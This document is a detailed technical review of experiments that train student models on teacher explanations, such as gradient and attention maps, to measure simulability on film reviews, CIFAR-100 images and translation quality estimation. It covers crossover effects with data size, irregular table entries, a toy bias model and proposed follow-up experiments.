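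The baselines are much lower than in the earlier study, where a BERT-base student without explanations reached 90.0 percent with 500 reviews and 92.6 percent with 2,000. The teachers differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but low baselines leave more room for explanations to help. A student that knew every review's true sentiment would score 91 percent. The baseline students score well below that, so an explanation could raise their scores by several points just by helping them recognize sentiment. Only the three SMaT results and last-layer attention with 2,000 reviews exceed 91 percent.

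The two studies disagree most clearly about integrated gradients. With attention regularization, the earlier study's BERT-base students gained about a point from integrated gradients with 1,000 or 2,000 reviews, while the later study's students lost accuracy at both sizes. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that leaving out top-k selection might explain why fixed explanations did worse in their study, but they did not test this.

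### Do gradients help only with very little data?

According to the paper, the gradient methods beat the baseline only when training data are very scarce, and "actually degrade simulability for larger amounts of data". Fernandes and colleagues count a gain as clear if the interquartile range lies entirely above that of the baseline. The same rule can identify clear losses. These are the intervals for film reviews:

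| Explanation | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.24 to 81.75 | 83.36 to 83.63 | 84.80 to 84.88 |
| Gradient L2 | 81.32 to 82.00 | 82.72 to 83.08 | 84.96 to 85.08 |
| Gradient × input | 84.79 to 84.88 | 80.95 to 81.36 | 83.59 to 84.99 |
| Integrated gradients | 82.59 to 82.99 | 81.72 to 81.87 | 84.03 to 85.03 |

With 500 reviews, gradient × input and integrated gradients clearly help. Gradient L2 does not, since its median is slightly below the baseline and the intervals overlap. So the first half of the claim holds for two of the three methods.

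All three gradient methods clearly hurt the student model with 1,000 reviews, but none clearly does with 2,000. With 2,000, the intervals for gradient × input and integrated gradients contain the baseline's whole interval, and the interval for gradient L2 lies above it. The evidence that gradients hurt with more data therefore comes only from the results with 1,000 reviews.

Gradient explanations did not become steadily more harmful as the data increased. Averaged over the three methods, the change in the students' accuracy was +1.4 points with 500 reviews, −1.5 with 1,000 and −0.6 with 2,000.

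Students trained with gradient × input or integrated gradients explanations unexpectedly get worse with twice as much data. With gradient × input, the student matches the teacher on 84.83 percent of reviews after training on 500, but on only 81.15 percent after training on 1,000. With integrated gradients, the drop is smaller, from 82.99 to 81.79 percent. The switch from gain to loss therefore comes partly from this decline, and not only from the baseline catching up.

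The interval rule is also lenient. If two groups of five students had the same distribution of accuracies, the ranges of their middle three results would not overlap about 21 percent of the time. The table on film reviews has 18 comparisons with the baseline, so chance would produce three or four apparent gains or losses. The differences of two or three points are many times larger than the intervals, so they are unlikely to come from the random seeds. The loss of 0.46 points for gradient L2 with 1,000 reviews is more likely to be due to chance.

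The choice of test reviews adds to the uncertainty from the seeds, since all students are tested on the same set and another set would give somewhat different scores. The paper doesn't state the size of the test set, but it may be 2,500 reviews, which would produce scores in steps of 0.04. Of the 63 medians and interval ends for film reviews, 60 are either multiples of 0.04 or 0.01 below such a multiple, a difference that rounding would explain. An accuracy of 85 percent on 2,500 reviews has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Comparisons between students are more precise than that if the students tend to get the same reviews wrong. Even so, the losses of 0.64 and 1.00 points with 2,000 training reviews could easily depend on which reviews were in the test.

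The earlier study partly supports the claim. When its BERT-base students learned through attention regularization, all three gradient methods did worse relative to the baseline with 2,000 reviews than with 500. But integrated gradients kept helping up to 8,000 reviews, and with multitask learning, the smallest training set was the one where all three methods hurt performance.

### Irregular entries in the film-review table

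The table's entry for gradient L2 with 2,000 reviews must contain an error, because the median is 84.78 but the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which must include the median, is 84.96 to 85.08. If the median is right, gradient L2 made almost no difference, but if the range is right, gradient L2 passes the study's test for a clear gain at the largest training size, which would contradict the claim about small training sets.

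Three pairs of results are also almost identical, including their intervals:

| First result | Second result |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input, 500 reviews: 84.83 (84.79 to 84.88) | No explanation, 2,000 reviews: 84.84 (84.80 to 84.88) |
| Integrated gradients, 500 reviews: 82.99 (82.59 to 82.99) | Attention from all layers, 500 reviews: 83.00 (82.60 to 83.00) |
| Attention from the last layer, 2,000 reviews: 91.47 (91.39 to 91.56) | SMaT, 500 reviews: 91.48 (91.40 to 91.56) |

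If the test set does contain 2,500 reviews, two different accuracies must be at least 0.04 points apart, so the results in each pair would be the same apart from rounding. The published numbers do not show whether these matches are coincidences.

Both gradient gains with 500 reviews are among these six results, including the largest gain of 3.11 points. They are the only evidence in the film-review experiment that gradient explanations help when data are scarce. The matches don't prove that either number is wrong, but rerunning these two settings would be more useful than any further analysis of the table.

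### Image classification

Fernandes and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The teacher, a Vision Transformer, cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a text model processes tokens. It labels 89 percent of the test images correctly.

Unlike the film-review students, these students train on images that the teacher has already trained on, so its labels may reveal less about the mistakes it makes on new images. The table shows the baseline's simulation accuracy and the changes in points:

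| Explanation | 2,250 images | 4,500 images | 9,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.16 | 84.02 | 85.20 |
| Gradient L2 | −0.19 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | −0.23 | −0.03 | +0.13 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.94 | −0.58 | −0.21 |
| Attention, all layers | +1.37 | +0.79 | +0.72 |
| Attention, last layer | +1.18 | +0.63 | +0.11 |
| Attention, SMaT | +1.93 | +1.40 | +0.76 |

No gradient method clearly helps at any size, but only two of the nine gradient results are clear losses, both for integrated gradients, with 2,250 and 4,500 images. The paper describes the gradient methods as always harmful here, although gradient × input is 0.13 points above the baseline with 9,000 images, and their intervals overlap.

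These results also go against the film-review pattern. Relative to the baseline, all three gradient methods did worst or nearly worst with the fewest images, and the loss from integrated gradients shrank steadily as data increased. But even the smallest set has 2,250 images, so we can't tell from this experiment what would happen with 500. That would also be far less data per category, an average of only five images compared with 250 film reviews for each of two labels.

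The attention explanations help most when there are few training images, whereas fixed attention on film reviews helped most with the largest training set. SMaT has the highest median at every size, but with 9,000 images it leads attention from all layers by only 0.04 points.

### Translation quality estimation

The third task is to score the quality of a machine translation from only the original sentence and its translation. The teacher is XLM-R-base, a multilingual transformer with 144 attention heads. Its training set contains 42,000 translations from six language pairs, and the students again use part of that set. The outputs are numbers instead of categories, so the experimenters measure simulability by the Pearson correlation between the student's scores and the teacher's. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion.

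| Explanation | 2,100 translations | 4,200 translations | 8,400 translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7457 | 0.7719 | 0.7891 |
| Gradient L2 | 0.8065 | 0.8535 | 0.8638 |
| Gradient × input | 0.6846 | 0.6922 | 0.7141 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.6686 | 0.7086 | 0.7036 |
| Attention, all layers | 0.8120 | 0.8193 | 0.8467 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.7486 | 0.7720 | 0.7798 |
| Attention, SMaT | 0.8156 | 0.8630 | 0.8561 |

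Gradient L2 has a higher median than the baseline at every size, by between 0.06 and 0.08. With 8,400 translations it has the highest median of all, ahead of SMaT. Gradient × input and integrated gradients clearly hurt at every size, by similar amounts. Gradient L2 is thus the only gradient method that helps here, although it made almost no difference on film reviews, and it helps even when data is not scarce.

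The paper's text contradicts these numbers. Fernandes and colleagues remark on the "very high simulability" of gradient L2, but three sentences later they write that gradient explanations always degrade simulability on this task, which is true only of the other two methods.

The gain from gradient L2 is less reliable with 4,200 translations than at the other sizes. Its interval, 0.7117 to 0.8544, contains the baseline's whole interval, so the gain is not clear by the study's test, although the table marks it as clear. With five runs, such an interval means that two students scored 0.7117 or less, well below the baseline, while three scored 0.8535 or more. Gradient L2 therefore seems to have helped some students a great deal and hurt others.

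Fernandes and colleagues attribute gradient L2's lead over SMaT with 8,400 translations to chance in sampling the students' training data, which might have left the language pairs unbalanced. Chance could account for a small difference between two good explanation methods, but it is a less convincing reason for an advantage over the baseline that appears at all three training-set sizes.

The heads SMaT used also varied by task. Treviso (2023) reports in *Selective Sparsity for Explainability with Applications to Translation Quality Estimation* that, on translations, SMaT used every head in the first layer and some heads in the middle and upper layers. For images, the relation between a head's layer and its coefficient was reversed. A fixed rule such as "use the last layer" would therefore not reproduce what SMaT learned, and last-layer attention did no better than the baseline on translations.

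### Corrections and reruns

The conference version of the paper and its revised preprint contain the same film-review numbers, including the impossible interval. Treviso, who led the study with Fernandes, reprinted the translation results in his doctoral thesis the following year and repeated the claim that gradient explanations always degrade simulability. The thesis omits the film-review and image tables, so it doesn't show which of the irregular entries are right.

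The README for *learning scaffold* mentions no correction either. The code was last changed on 19 May 2022, before the conference version appeared, according to a check two years later by Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software. The README includes instructions for running the original experiments and a ready-made configuration for film reviews, so other researchers could repeat the two settings behind the claim about small training sets.

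## Why might gradient explanations help only when training data are scarce?

Nobody has run an experiment that isolates the cause. The simplest explanation is that an imperfect gradient explanation stabilizes a student trained on few examples but misleads one trained on many. Gains would then turn into losses as training data increase, which matches only some of the published results. The way Fernandes and colleagues converted scores into maps may also have weakened the gradient explanations. In related research, where students learn to match a teacher's gradients directly, the gains also tend to be largest with little data, but they don't always turn into losses.

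### A toy model of an imperfect hint

Suppose a statistician estimates a mean from n measurements. Each measurement has a random error with variance σ², so the average of the measurements, $\bar x$, has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The statistician also has a hint, $h$, which is off by a fixed amount $b$, and mixes the two:

$$\hat\mu=(1-w)\,\bar x+w\,h$$

The expected squared error of this estimate is

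$$(1-w)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+w^2b^2$$

The hint shrinks the random error in the first term but adds an error of its own in the second, and more measurements do nothing to reduce that second term. The mixture beats the plain average only if

$$n<\frac{\sigma^2(2-w)}{w\,b^2}$$

With σ = 1, w = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the crossover is at n = 900:

| Expected squared error | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 |
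|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0.00200 | 0.00100 | 0.00050 |
| Hint with weight 0.2 | 0.00168 | 0.00104 | 0.00072 |
| Hint with the best weight for that n | 0.00167 | 0.00091 | 0.00048 |

This is only a toy model, with numbers chosen to put the crossover between 500 and 1,000, but it shares an important feature with the experiment. Fernandes and colleagues average both the label loss and the explanation penalty over the training reviews, and they keep the penalty's weight β the same at every training size. In the toy model, minimizing the average squared distance to the measurements plus β times the squared distance to the hint gives w = β/(1 + β), so the hint has the same weight however many measurements there are.

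In the last row of the table, the hint's weight decreases as the training set grows. The best weight falls from 0.17 at n = 500 to 0.05 at n = 2,000, and the hint then helps at every size, but by less as n increases.

Real students receive a separate map with each review, so some mistakes can cancel out. Suppose the statistician gets a new hint with every measurement, each right on average but with a random error of variance τ². The second term becomes w²τ²/n, which shrinks as fast as the first, so whether the hints help no longer depends on n. A crossover therefore requires maps that are wrong in the same way across many reviews, for example because they always give names too much weight.

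The toy model also makes two predictions that the film-review results contradict. The first is that the harm grows with the amount of data, but the losses from gradient × input and integrated gradients were smaller with 2,000 reviews than with 1,000. The second is that more data always reduce the error, but students with gradient × input did worse with 1,000 reviews than with 500.

It also doesn't predict that attention's gains would grow. Even a perfect hint, with b = 0, helps less as measurements accumulate, because their average is already close to the truth. Yet the gain from all-layer attention grew from 1.3 points with 500 reviews to 5.2 with 2,000.

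### Random highlights

If explanations steady a student regardless of what they contain, randomly chosen words should help too. Pruthi and colleagues included this control. The table shows the change in simulation accuracy, in points, at the smaller and then the larger training size:

| Student | Training method | Reviews | Random words | Gradient L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | multitask | 4,000, then 8,000 | +4.7, then +1.3 | +6.2, then +1.8 |
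| BERT-base | multitask | 4,000, then 8,000 | +0.5, then −0.4 | +0.7, then −0.7 |
| BERT-large | multitask | 4,000, then 8,000 | +0.6, then −0.1 | +0.1, then −0.5 |
| BiLSTM with attention | multitask | 4,000, then 8,000 | +0.2, then 0.0 | +1.3, then +0.7 |
| BERT-base | attention regularization | 1,000, then 2,000 | −0.9, then −0.2 | +0.1, then −0.2 |
| BERT-large | attention regularization | 1,000, then 2,000 | −0.2, then +0.1 | +0.3, then +0.1 |
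| BiLSTM with attention | attention regularization | 1,000, then 2,000 | 0.0, then +0.1 | +0.8, then +1.8 |

When the four students are trained with multitask learning, random words help all of them less, or start to hurt, as the training data grow. Gradient L2 shows almost the same pattern for the plain BiLSTM and BERT-base, so most of its apparent benefit for these two students may come from having a second task to learn, whatever that task is.

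Pruthi and colleagues expected multitask learning to bring no benefit if the explanations held no extra information about the prediction. But random words, which hold no such information, raised the BiLSTM's accuracy by 4.7 points. The label code, which marks words by position, raised it by 6.3 points, slightly more than gradient L2 did.

However, this student's baseline jumps from 71.1 percent with 4,000 reviews to 85.1 percent with 8,000, which suggests that some of the runs with less training data failed. If so, almost any change to training might have helped. The published table also doesn't mark the gain from random words as statistically significant, although it does mark a smaller gain from DeepLIFT.

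With attention regularization the pattern reverses. Random words have no effect or do harm with the smaller training set, and the harm fades as data grow. This fits the version of the toy model with independent errors, since randomly chosen words point in no consistent direction. A steadying effect from arbitrary hints therefore can't explain gains under attention regularization, the method Fernandes and colleagues used. They did not test random explanations, so their own gains with 500 reviews lack this check.

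### Human highlights

Even good explanations can lose value as data accumulate. Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT-base students on film reviews that people had both labelled and highlighted:

| Training | 600 reviews | 900 reviews | 1,200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Attention regularization | 81.5 (+6.0) | 83.1 (+4.1) | 84.0 (+2.9) |
| Multitask learning | 75.2 (−0.3) | 80.0 (+1.0) | 82.5 (+1.4) |

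With attention regularization, the gain halves when the number of reviews doubles, but it stays positive. A student trained on 600 highlighted reviews still predicts the classifier better than one trained on 1,200 plain reviews. The share of the baseline's errors that the highlights remove also falls, from 24 to 15 percent, so having fewer errors left to correct only partly explains the smaller gain.

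The shrinking gain is unsurprising, because the student eventually learns from the labels much of what it would have learned from the highlights. But this doesn't explain why the gradient methods went from helping to hurting.

The multitask row shows the opposite trend. The trend also differed between methods on question answering, where people had linked phrases in each question to phrases in the passage. With 500, 1,500 and 2,500 examples, attention regularization raised the student's F1 score by 2.3, 3.5 and 3.6 points, while a loss that rewarded attention between linked phrases raised it by 8.4, 5.9 and 5.0 points. Both students received the same human annotations, so whether gains grow or shrink with more data depends partly on how the student uses the annotations.

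This may also help explain why attention's gains grow in the later study. A student might benefit from a map only once it has seen enough reviews to learn to reproduce it. Pruthi and colleagues give a similar reason for the slow start of multitask learning, but nobody has tested this explanation on the later study's students.

### Turning gradient scores into a map

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that their fixed explanations did poorly because they applied a softmax to the scores without top-k selection. For gradient methods this can cause two kinds of damage. Here are four invented scores:

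| Score | Softmax | Softmax after dividing all scores by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.255 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.250 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.250 |
| −1.5 | 0.02 | 0.246 |

The word with a score of −1.5 is the second most influential of the four, but the softmax gives it the lowest weight. Top-k selection would also drop this word unless the experimenter ranked by absolute value, so the lack of top-k selection is only part of the problem.

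The last column shows the effect of scale. Dividing the scores by 100 doesn't change the ranking of the words, so top-k selection would mark the same ones. But the softmax map becomes almost uniform, and the student then gets a penalty for attending to any word more than the others. At the other extreme, if one token in a 200-token review has a score of 10 and the rest have 0, that token gets 99 percent of the weight in the map.

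The teacher's confidence can cause such differences in scale. If the scores are computed from probabilities rather than logits, they contain the factor p(1 − p), which is about 1/100 for a review that the teacher labels with 99 percent confidence. The reviews that the teacher labels most confidently would then have the flattest maps. The paper doesn't specify whether it used probabilities or logits.

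The loss of negative evidence could explain the odd results on translation quality, where gradient L2 helped at every training size and the two signed methods always hurt. A mistranslated word should lower the predicted quality, so gradient × input would tend to give it a negative score. The softmax would then give little weight to the words that the student needs to attend to. Gradient L2 has no negative scores, so it avoids this problem.

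On film reviews, though, the signed methods were the ones that helped when the student trained on 500 reviews, while gradient L2 made no difference. The teacher's map for a given review is also the same whether the student trains on 500 reviews or 2,000. A bad format can make a map misleading, but it can't by itself make the map helpful at one training-set size and harmful at another. It would have to combine with something that changes with the amount of data, as the bias does in the toy model.

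Students can lose their gains even with top-k selection. In the earlier study, multitask learning with gradient L2 raised the BERT-base student's accuracy by 0.7 points with 4,000 reviews but lowered it by 0.7 points with 8,000. Students with 500 reviews also did better with the full list of attention weights than with the top tenth of words, so keeping every score is not harmful in itself.

### The weight of the explanation

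In the toy model, the later study's penalty weights of 5 for attention maps and 0.2 for gradient maps correspond to hint weights of 0.83 and 0.17. If both hints had a bias of 0.1, the attention hint would start to hurt at n = 140 and the gradient hint at n = 1,100. The small weight should therefore have kept bad gradient maps from hurting students until the training set was larger.

The smaller weight for gradients did not protect students with 1,000 reviews, possibly because the best weight differs between training sizes. Fernandes and colleagues chose this weight because it worked better, but they do not say at which size. A weight chosen for students with 500 reviews would tend to favour gradients at that size and could be too large for students with more reviews.

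Because the weight on the explanation was fixed across training-set sizes, the published result shows what happens when a student keeps relying on gradient maps to the same degree. It does not show that the maps contain nothing useful once data are plentiful. An experimenter who tuned the weight separately at each size could always turn the explanation off by setting the weight to zero, so the explanation would hurt the student only by chance.

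The unequal weights also make it harder to compare explanation methods. Attention's advantage with 2,000 reviews might be smaller at a weight of 0.2, but the published results don't include that test.

### Do gains from matching gradients also fade?

Several research groups have trained students to match their own gradients to a teacher's. This tests what a student can learn from gradients more directly than the film-review experiments, where the student matches its attention to a gradient map. In most of the gradient-matching experiments, the gains are largest with little data. With more data, some gains shrink and others become losses, though a few cases show the opposite pattern.

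*Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) trains a network to match both the values and the derivatives of a function. Derivatives reduce the number of training points needed. If the function is made of straight segments, for example, one point and its slope are enough to identify a segment, whereas values alone require two points. In tests with 20, 100 or 10,000 training points, adding derivatives greatly reduced the error on six of seven standard functions. The benefit was larger with few points but was still present with 10,000.

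The exception was Ackley's function, whose surface is covered in small bumps. Derivatives hurt when there were few points and helped once there were enough. The slope on one bump is little help in predicting the next, so a student with few examples can generalize wrongly from it. A text classifier with very noisy gradients might likewise be harder to learn from when data are scarce.

Two theoretical results in the same paper support the idea that wrong hints do more damage as data grow. At any finite set of points, some network can match any values and any slopes exactly, even if the slopes belong to a different function. Across a continuous region, however, if the slopes are wrong anywhere, the network must miss either the values or the slopes by at least some fixed amount. A student can therefore match wrong hints on a few examples and still get every label right, but it can't keep doing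 both as examples are added. The results don't give the number of examples at which this happens, and 2,000 reviews cover a tiny part of the space of possible texts.

The closest parallel to the film-review claim comes from images. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, trained a four-layer student to imitate a nine-layer teacher on CIFAR-100. The Jacobian is the table of all derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs, and they used an approximation to it. These are the student's accuracies against the true labels, which were also part of its training:

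| Images per category | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching outputs | 12.13 | 26.97 | 33.92 | 46.47 | 50.92 | 56.65 |
| Matching outputs and gradients | 13.78 | 33.39 | 39.55 | 49.49 | 52.43 | 54.57 |
| Change | +1.65 | +6.42 | +5.63 | +3.02 | +1.51 | −2.08 |

With 100 categories, gradients go from helping the student to hurting it somewhere between 10,000 and 50,000 images, a far larger number than in the film-review experiment. When the student trained without the true labels, gradients lowered its score by 5.3 points on the full set.

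These gradients describe the teacher almost exactly, but they can still hurt the student. A small network may be unable to match both the outputs and the gradients of a larger one, in which case training it to match the gradients makes it match the outputs less well. Srinivas and Fleuret also connect gradient matching to training on slightly noisy copies of the inputs. Such copies are most useful when there are few real examples, which would explain why the gain from gradients shrinks as training data grow.

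*AD-KD* (2023) applies the idea to text with a version of integrated gradients. It trains a six-layer BERT student to match the maps of a 12-layer BERT teacher on the eight tasks of the GLUE benchmark. Adding the maps to ordinary imitation of the teacher improved results on all eight tasks, by 0.3 to 4.7 points. The gain was 0.3 points on a task with about 7,000 training examples and 1.0 on one with about 108,000, so gradient-based maps can still help a text model with that much training data. Comparing the two gains reveals little about the effect of size, though, because the tasks use different measures and the paper didn't vary the amount of data within a task.

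The way the method processes scores may be part of the reason. It ignores signs and rescales each map to unit length. The four scores in the softmax example would become 0.80, 0.04, 0 and 0.60 whatever their original scale, so strong negative evidence still gets a large weight. The main experiments use only one point on the path, the input itself. This reduces the method to the gradient at the input multiplied by the difference from the padding token, so the gains don't show that integrating along the path helps.

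Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, measured agreement between student and teacher, which is the same as simulation accuracy. Their student models learned to match GradCAM maps, which use gradients to find the important regions of an image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the maps raised agreement from 55.5 to 61.7 percent with 50 images per category, a gain of 6.2 points. The gain fell to 1.3 points with 200 images per category and 0.4 points with the full set. The researchers tuned the weight of the explanation separately for each setting, which may be why the maps never lowered agreement.

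### Newer evidence on scarce data

Work from 2025 shows both a similar crossover and a theoretical reason not to expect one in general. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses edited texts instead of gradients. A language model rewrites a review as little as possible so that the label should flip, and the teacher confirms that its prediction does flip. The student then trains on equal numbers of original and edited reviews, while the baseline student gets the same total number of originals. On IMDb, with DeBERTa models, a newer family than BERT, these were the students' accuracies:

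| Training texts in total | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 71.4 | 81.7 | 87.5 | 89.6 | 91.2 | 91.7 |
| Half originals, half edited | 83.5 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 89.9 | 90.7 | 91.3 |

The 12-point gain with eight texts disappears by 64 texts. The paper suggests that the edited texts help because they lie close to the boundary between the teacher's two labels, where each example is most informative about the boundary's position. With hundreds of reviews, enough of the unedited ones may already lie near the boundary.

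The losses of 0.5 and 0.4 points with 128 and 512 texts are smaller than the variation between runs, so they may be due to chance. The student with edited texts is also trained on only half as many real reviews, which could cause a loss even if the explanations are good. On another task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the edited texts still added 2.0 points with 512 texts.

Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, calculated when gradient data help a simple network whose hidden layer is random and fixed, so that only the output weights are trained. Such a network predicts worst when it has just enough weights to fit its training data exactly. Without gradients, this happens when the number of trainable weights equals the number of examples. If each example also comes with one number about the gradient, the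 network has twice as many values to fit, so for the same number of weights its error peaks at half as many examples.

A network with 1,000 trainable weights would therefore do worst with 1,000 examples when trained without gradients, and with 500 when trained with them. Adding gradients would hurt near 500 examples and help near 1,000, which is the opposite of the film-review pattern. Fisher and colleagues found that gradients helped mainly when the network had fewer weights than training data. For very large networks, training with gradients could not predict the outputs better than ordinary training.

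A pretrained student has millions of weights and trains on at most a few thousand reviews, so it resembles the very large networks. But its hidden layers also learn, and they have already learned a great deal about language in pretraining, so the calculation doesn't predict its results. The calculation does show that having few examples isn't enough to make gradients useful, because the student's size also matters.

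### Experiments that would separate the causes

The film-review experiment is small by current standards, and a few additions to it would distinguish most of these explanations:

| Change to the experiment | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Tune the explanation's weight separately at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 reviews | If the losses vanish, the fixed weight caused them |
| Give students the same gradient scores as a softmax map and as top-k marks | If only the softmax version hurts, the format is to blame |
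| Shuffle each gradient map among the words of its review | If students with 500 reviews still gain, the choice of words is not what helps them |
| Add wrong words to human highlights, either at random or always of the same kind | If only consistent errors produce a crossover, the toy model has the right mechanism |

Shuffling is a stricter control than random highlights because a shuffled map has the same mix of high and low scores as the real one. A uniform map would be a useful additional control, since the softmax can turn weak gradient scores into a nearly uniform one.

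Pruthi and colleagues have already done part of the last experiment by deleting human highlights at random. But deletion removes correct hints without adding false ones, so it doesn't test whether false hints become more harmful as the amount of training data grows.

Each comparison should also include attention maps, with the same range of weights, and more training sizes between 250 and 8,000 reviews. The number of training updates should be the same for every size. If the number of passes through the data were fixed instead, the student would train longer on larger sets, and an effect of longer training could look like an effect of more data.

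Experiments also need to vary the training method. Nourbakhsh and colleagues inserted one set of maps into a French-to-English translation student in four ways. Multiplying the student's attention by the map raised its BLEU score by 29.6 points, while the other three raised it by 20.9 to 27.2. If the crossover appears with only one training method, it is a property of that method and not of gradient explanations in general.

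## Does attention lead because it explains better or because the student also uses attention?

Attention seems to lead for both reasons. Attention maps help more than gradient L2 and gradient × input even when the student has no attention layer, so the student's use of attention can't be the whole reason. But attention reliably beats integrated gradients only when the student is a transformer like the teacher.

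### Why attention maps may be easier to match

Under attention regularization, the training loss compares the student's attention with a map from the teacher. A student identical to the teacher could match that map perfectly if it came from attention, but would usually incur a penalty if it came from gradients.

Suppose the teacher's attention to three words is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while its gradient map is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the student copied the teacher exactly, its attention would have a divergence of 0 from the attention map and 0.58 from the gradient map. Training on the gradient map would therefore push the student away from the teacher. If attention and gradients differ in consistent ways, training on more reviews won't cancel this error.

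The argument closely fits the study by Fernandes and colleagues, because the student's map and the teacher's attention map use the same formula. It fits the study by Pruthi and colleagues less well. They give every marked token equal weight, so a student that copied the teacher exactly would incur some penalty even with attention marks.

Attention maps might also help a student predict the teacher without explaining any of the teacher's labels. The student has to learn which positions should exchange information, and copying the teacher's attention could make that easier.

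### Copying attention to train better networks

Engineers copied attention between networks before anyone used it to compare explanations. In *Paying More Attention to Attention*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) trained student image networks to match a teacher's attention maps. The networks had no attention layers, and the maps showed the total strength of a layer's activations at each position in the image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, matching the maps lowered one student's error from 8.77 to 7.93 percent. Matching all the activations, which contain more information than the maps, lowered it only to 8.51 percent.

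They also let a student match the teacher's gradients with its own gradients, so neither kind of map had to be matched in a foreign format. These are the errors from that experiment:

| Training | Error, percent |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 13.5 |
| Penalty for large gradients, no teacher | 12.5 |
| Matching the teacher's gradients | 12.1 |
| Penalty if mirroring the image doesn't mirror the gradients, no teacher | 11.8 |
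| Matching the teacher's activation maps | 11.2 |

Gradients helped, but activation maps helped more. Most of the 1.4-point gain from gradients may not have come from the teacher, since keeping the student's gradients small was enough to gain 1.0 point. This evidence is weak because each figure comes from a single run, the gradients and activation maps came from different teachers, and activation maps are not the attention weights of a transformer.

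Copying attention weights became a way to compress language models. In *TinyBERT*, Jiao, Yin and colleagues (2019) trained a four-layer student to match the attention logits in every third layer of a 12-layer BERT, head by head. Removing this part of the training lowered the student's average score on the development tests from 75.6 to 71.0, while removing the part that matched the layers' output vectors lowered it only to 72.9.

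For a text of 128 tokens, this student has to match about 786,000 attention logits, more than anyone could read as an explanation. *MiniLM* (2020) copies attention from the last layer only, but it also copies the dot products between value vectors. These teach the student something about the values, which attention weights don't include.

These students copied more than attention. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024) isolates attention with a method called Attention Copy. The student starts with random weights and uses the teacher's attention maps in place of its own, but learns all its other calculations. The teacher must also process every test image, because the student never learns to produce the maps.

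Attention copied in this way doesn't always help. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports tests with 20 pretrained teachers from 11 model families. Seven families improved the student's accuracy, by up to 13.9 points, and the other four reduced it, by up to 5.1 points. The direction of the effect did not change with the random seed, or when students learned to imitate the attention maps instead of copying them. All these teachers and students use attention, so a shared format is not enough to produce a gain. The gains support the other half of the objection, because they show that attention can teach a network a great deal without explaining any particular prediction.

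### A student without attention

Pruthi and colleagues anticipated the objection and answered it with their BiLSTM student that has no attention layer. These are its simulation accuracies with multitask learning:

| Explanation | 4,000 reviews | 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Gradient L2 | 77.3 | 86.9 |
| Gradient × input | 77.0 | 85.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 78.8 | 87.3 |
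| Layer conductance | 79.5 | 87.4 |
| Attention | 78.1 | 88.3 |

Attention explanations can help a student that has no attention to align. They raise this student's accuracy by 7.0 points with 4,000 reviews and by 3.2 with 8,000. Randomly chosen words raise it by 4.7 and 1.3 points, so about two points of the gain at each size depend on which words attention marks.

The reply is also weaker as a defence of attention's first place, because attention does not lead at both training sizes. With 4,000 reviews, integrated gradients beats attention by 0.7 points, and layer conductance, another gradient-based method, does best of all. With 8,000 reviews, attention beats integrated gradients by 1.0 point.

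The other students show where attention's lead comes from. This table gives the simulation accuracy with attention explanations minus the accuracy with integrated gradients, in points:

| Student | Training method | Smaller training set | Larger training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | attention regularization | +1.3 | +1.6 |
| BERT-base | multitask | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| BERT-large | attention regularization | +0.6 | +1.0 |
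| BERT-large | multitask | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| BiLSTM with attention | attention regularization | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| BiLSTM with attention | multitask | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| BiLSTM | multitask | −0.7 | +1.0 |

For the two BERT students, attention's average lead is 1.1 points with attention regularization and 1.2 with multitask learning. If attention led simply because the student also uses attention, the lead should be larger with attention regularization, which trains the student's own attention to match the explanation. An attention layer in the student is also not enough to produce a lead, since the BiLSTM with attention shows none on average.

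Attention's lead depends instead on how closely the student resembles the teacher, which is a BERT-base model. The lead averages 1.45 points for BERT-base students, 0.85 for BERT-large students and almost nothing for BiLSTM students. Results from the four additional settings of the BiLSTM with attention are consistent with this, since attention beats integrated gradients in four of the eight comparisons across both training methods.

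The BERT students share an architecture and a style of pretraining with the teacher, so these results can't separate the effects of the two. A BERT-base student may also start from the same pretrained weights as the teacher, in which case its attention heads would already behave much like the teacher's. Training a student from an unrelated pretrained transformer would help show which similarity matters.

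By contrast, attention still leads gradient L2 and gradient × input in all six BiLSTM results, by 0.3 to 2.5 points. The reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that attention looks better than simple gradients only because of its format, but not to the same claim about integrated gradients.

### The same map with different head weights

An experiment by Fernandes and colleagues shows how much a map's score can depend on the student's way of matching it. On translation quality estimation, they replaced sparsemax, which sets the coefficients of the attention heads, with a softmax, with 1.5-entmax (a function between the two) or with no function at all. These are the correlations between the student's scores and the teacher's with 4,200 training examples, where the student without explanations reaches 0.7719:

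| Function | Attention, all layers | Attention, last layer | SMaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax | 0.8193 | 0.7720 | 0.8630 |
| Softmax | 0.7345 | 0.7697 | 0.7439 |
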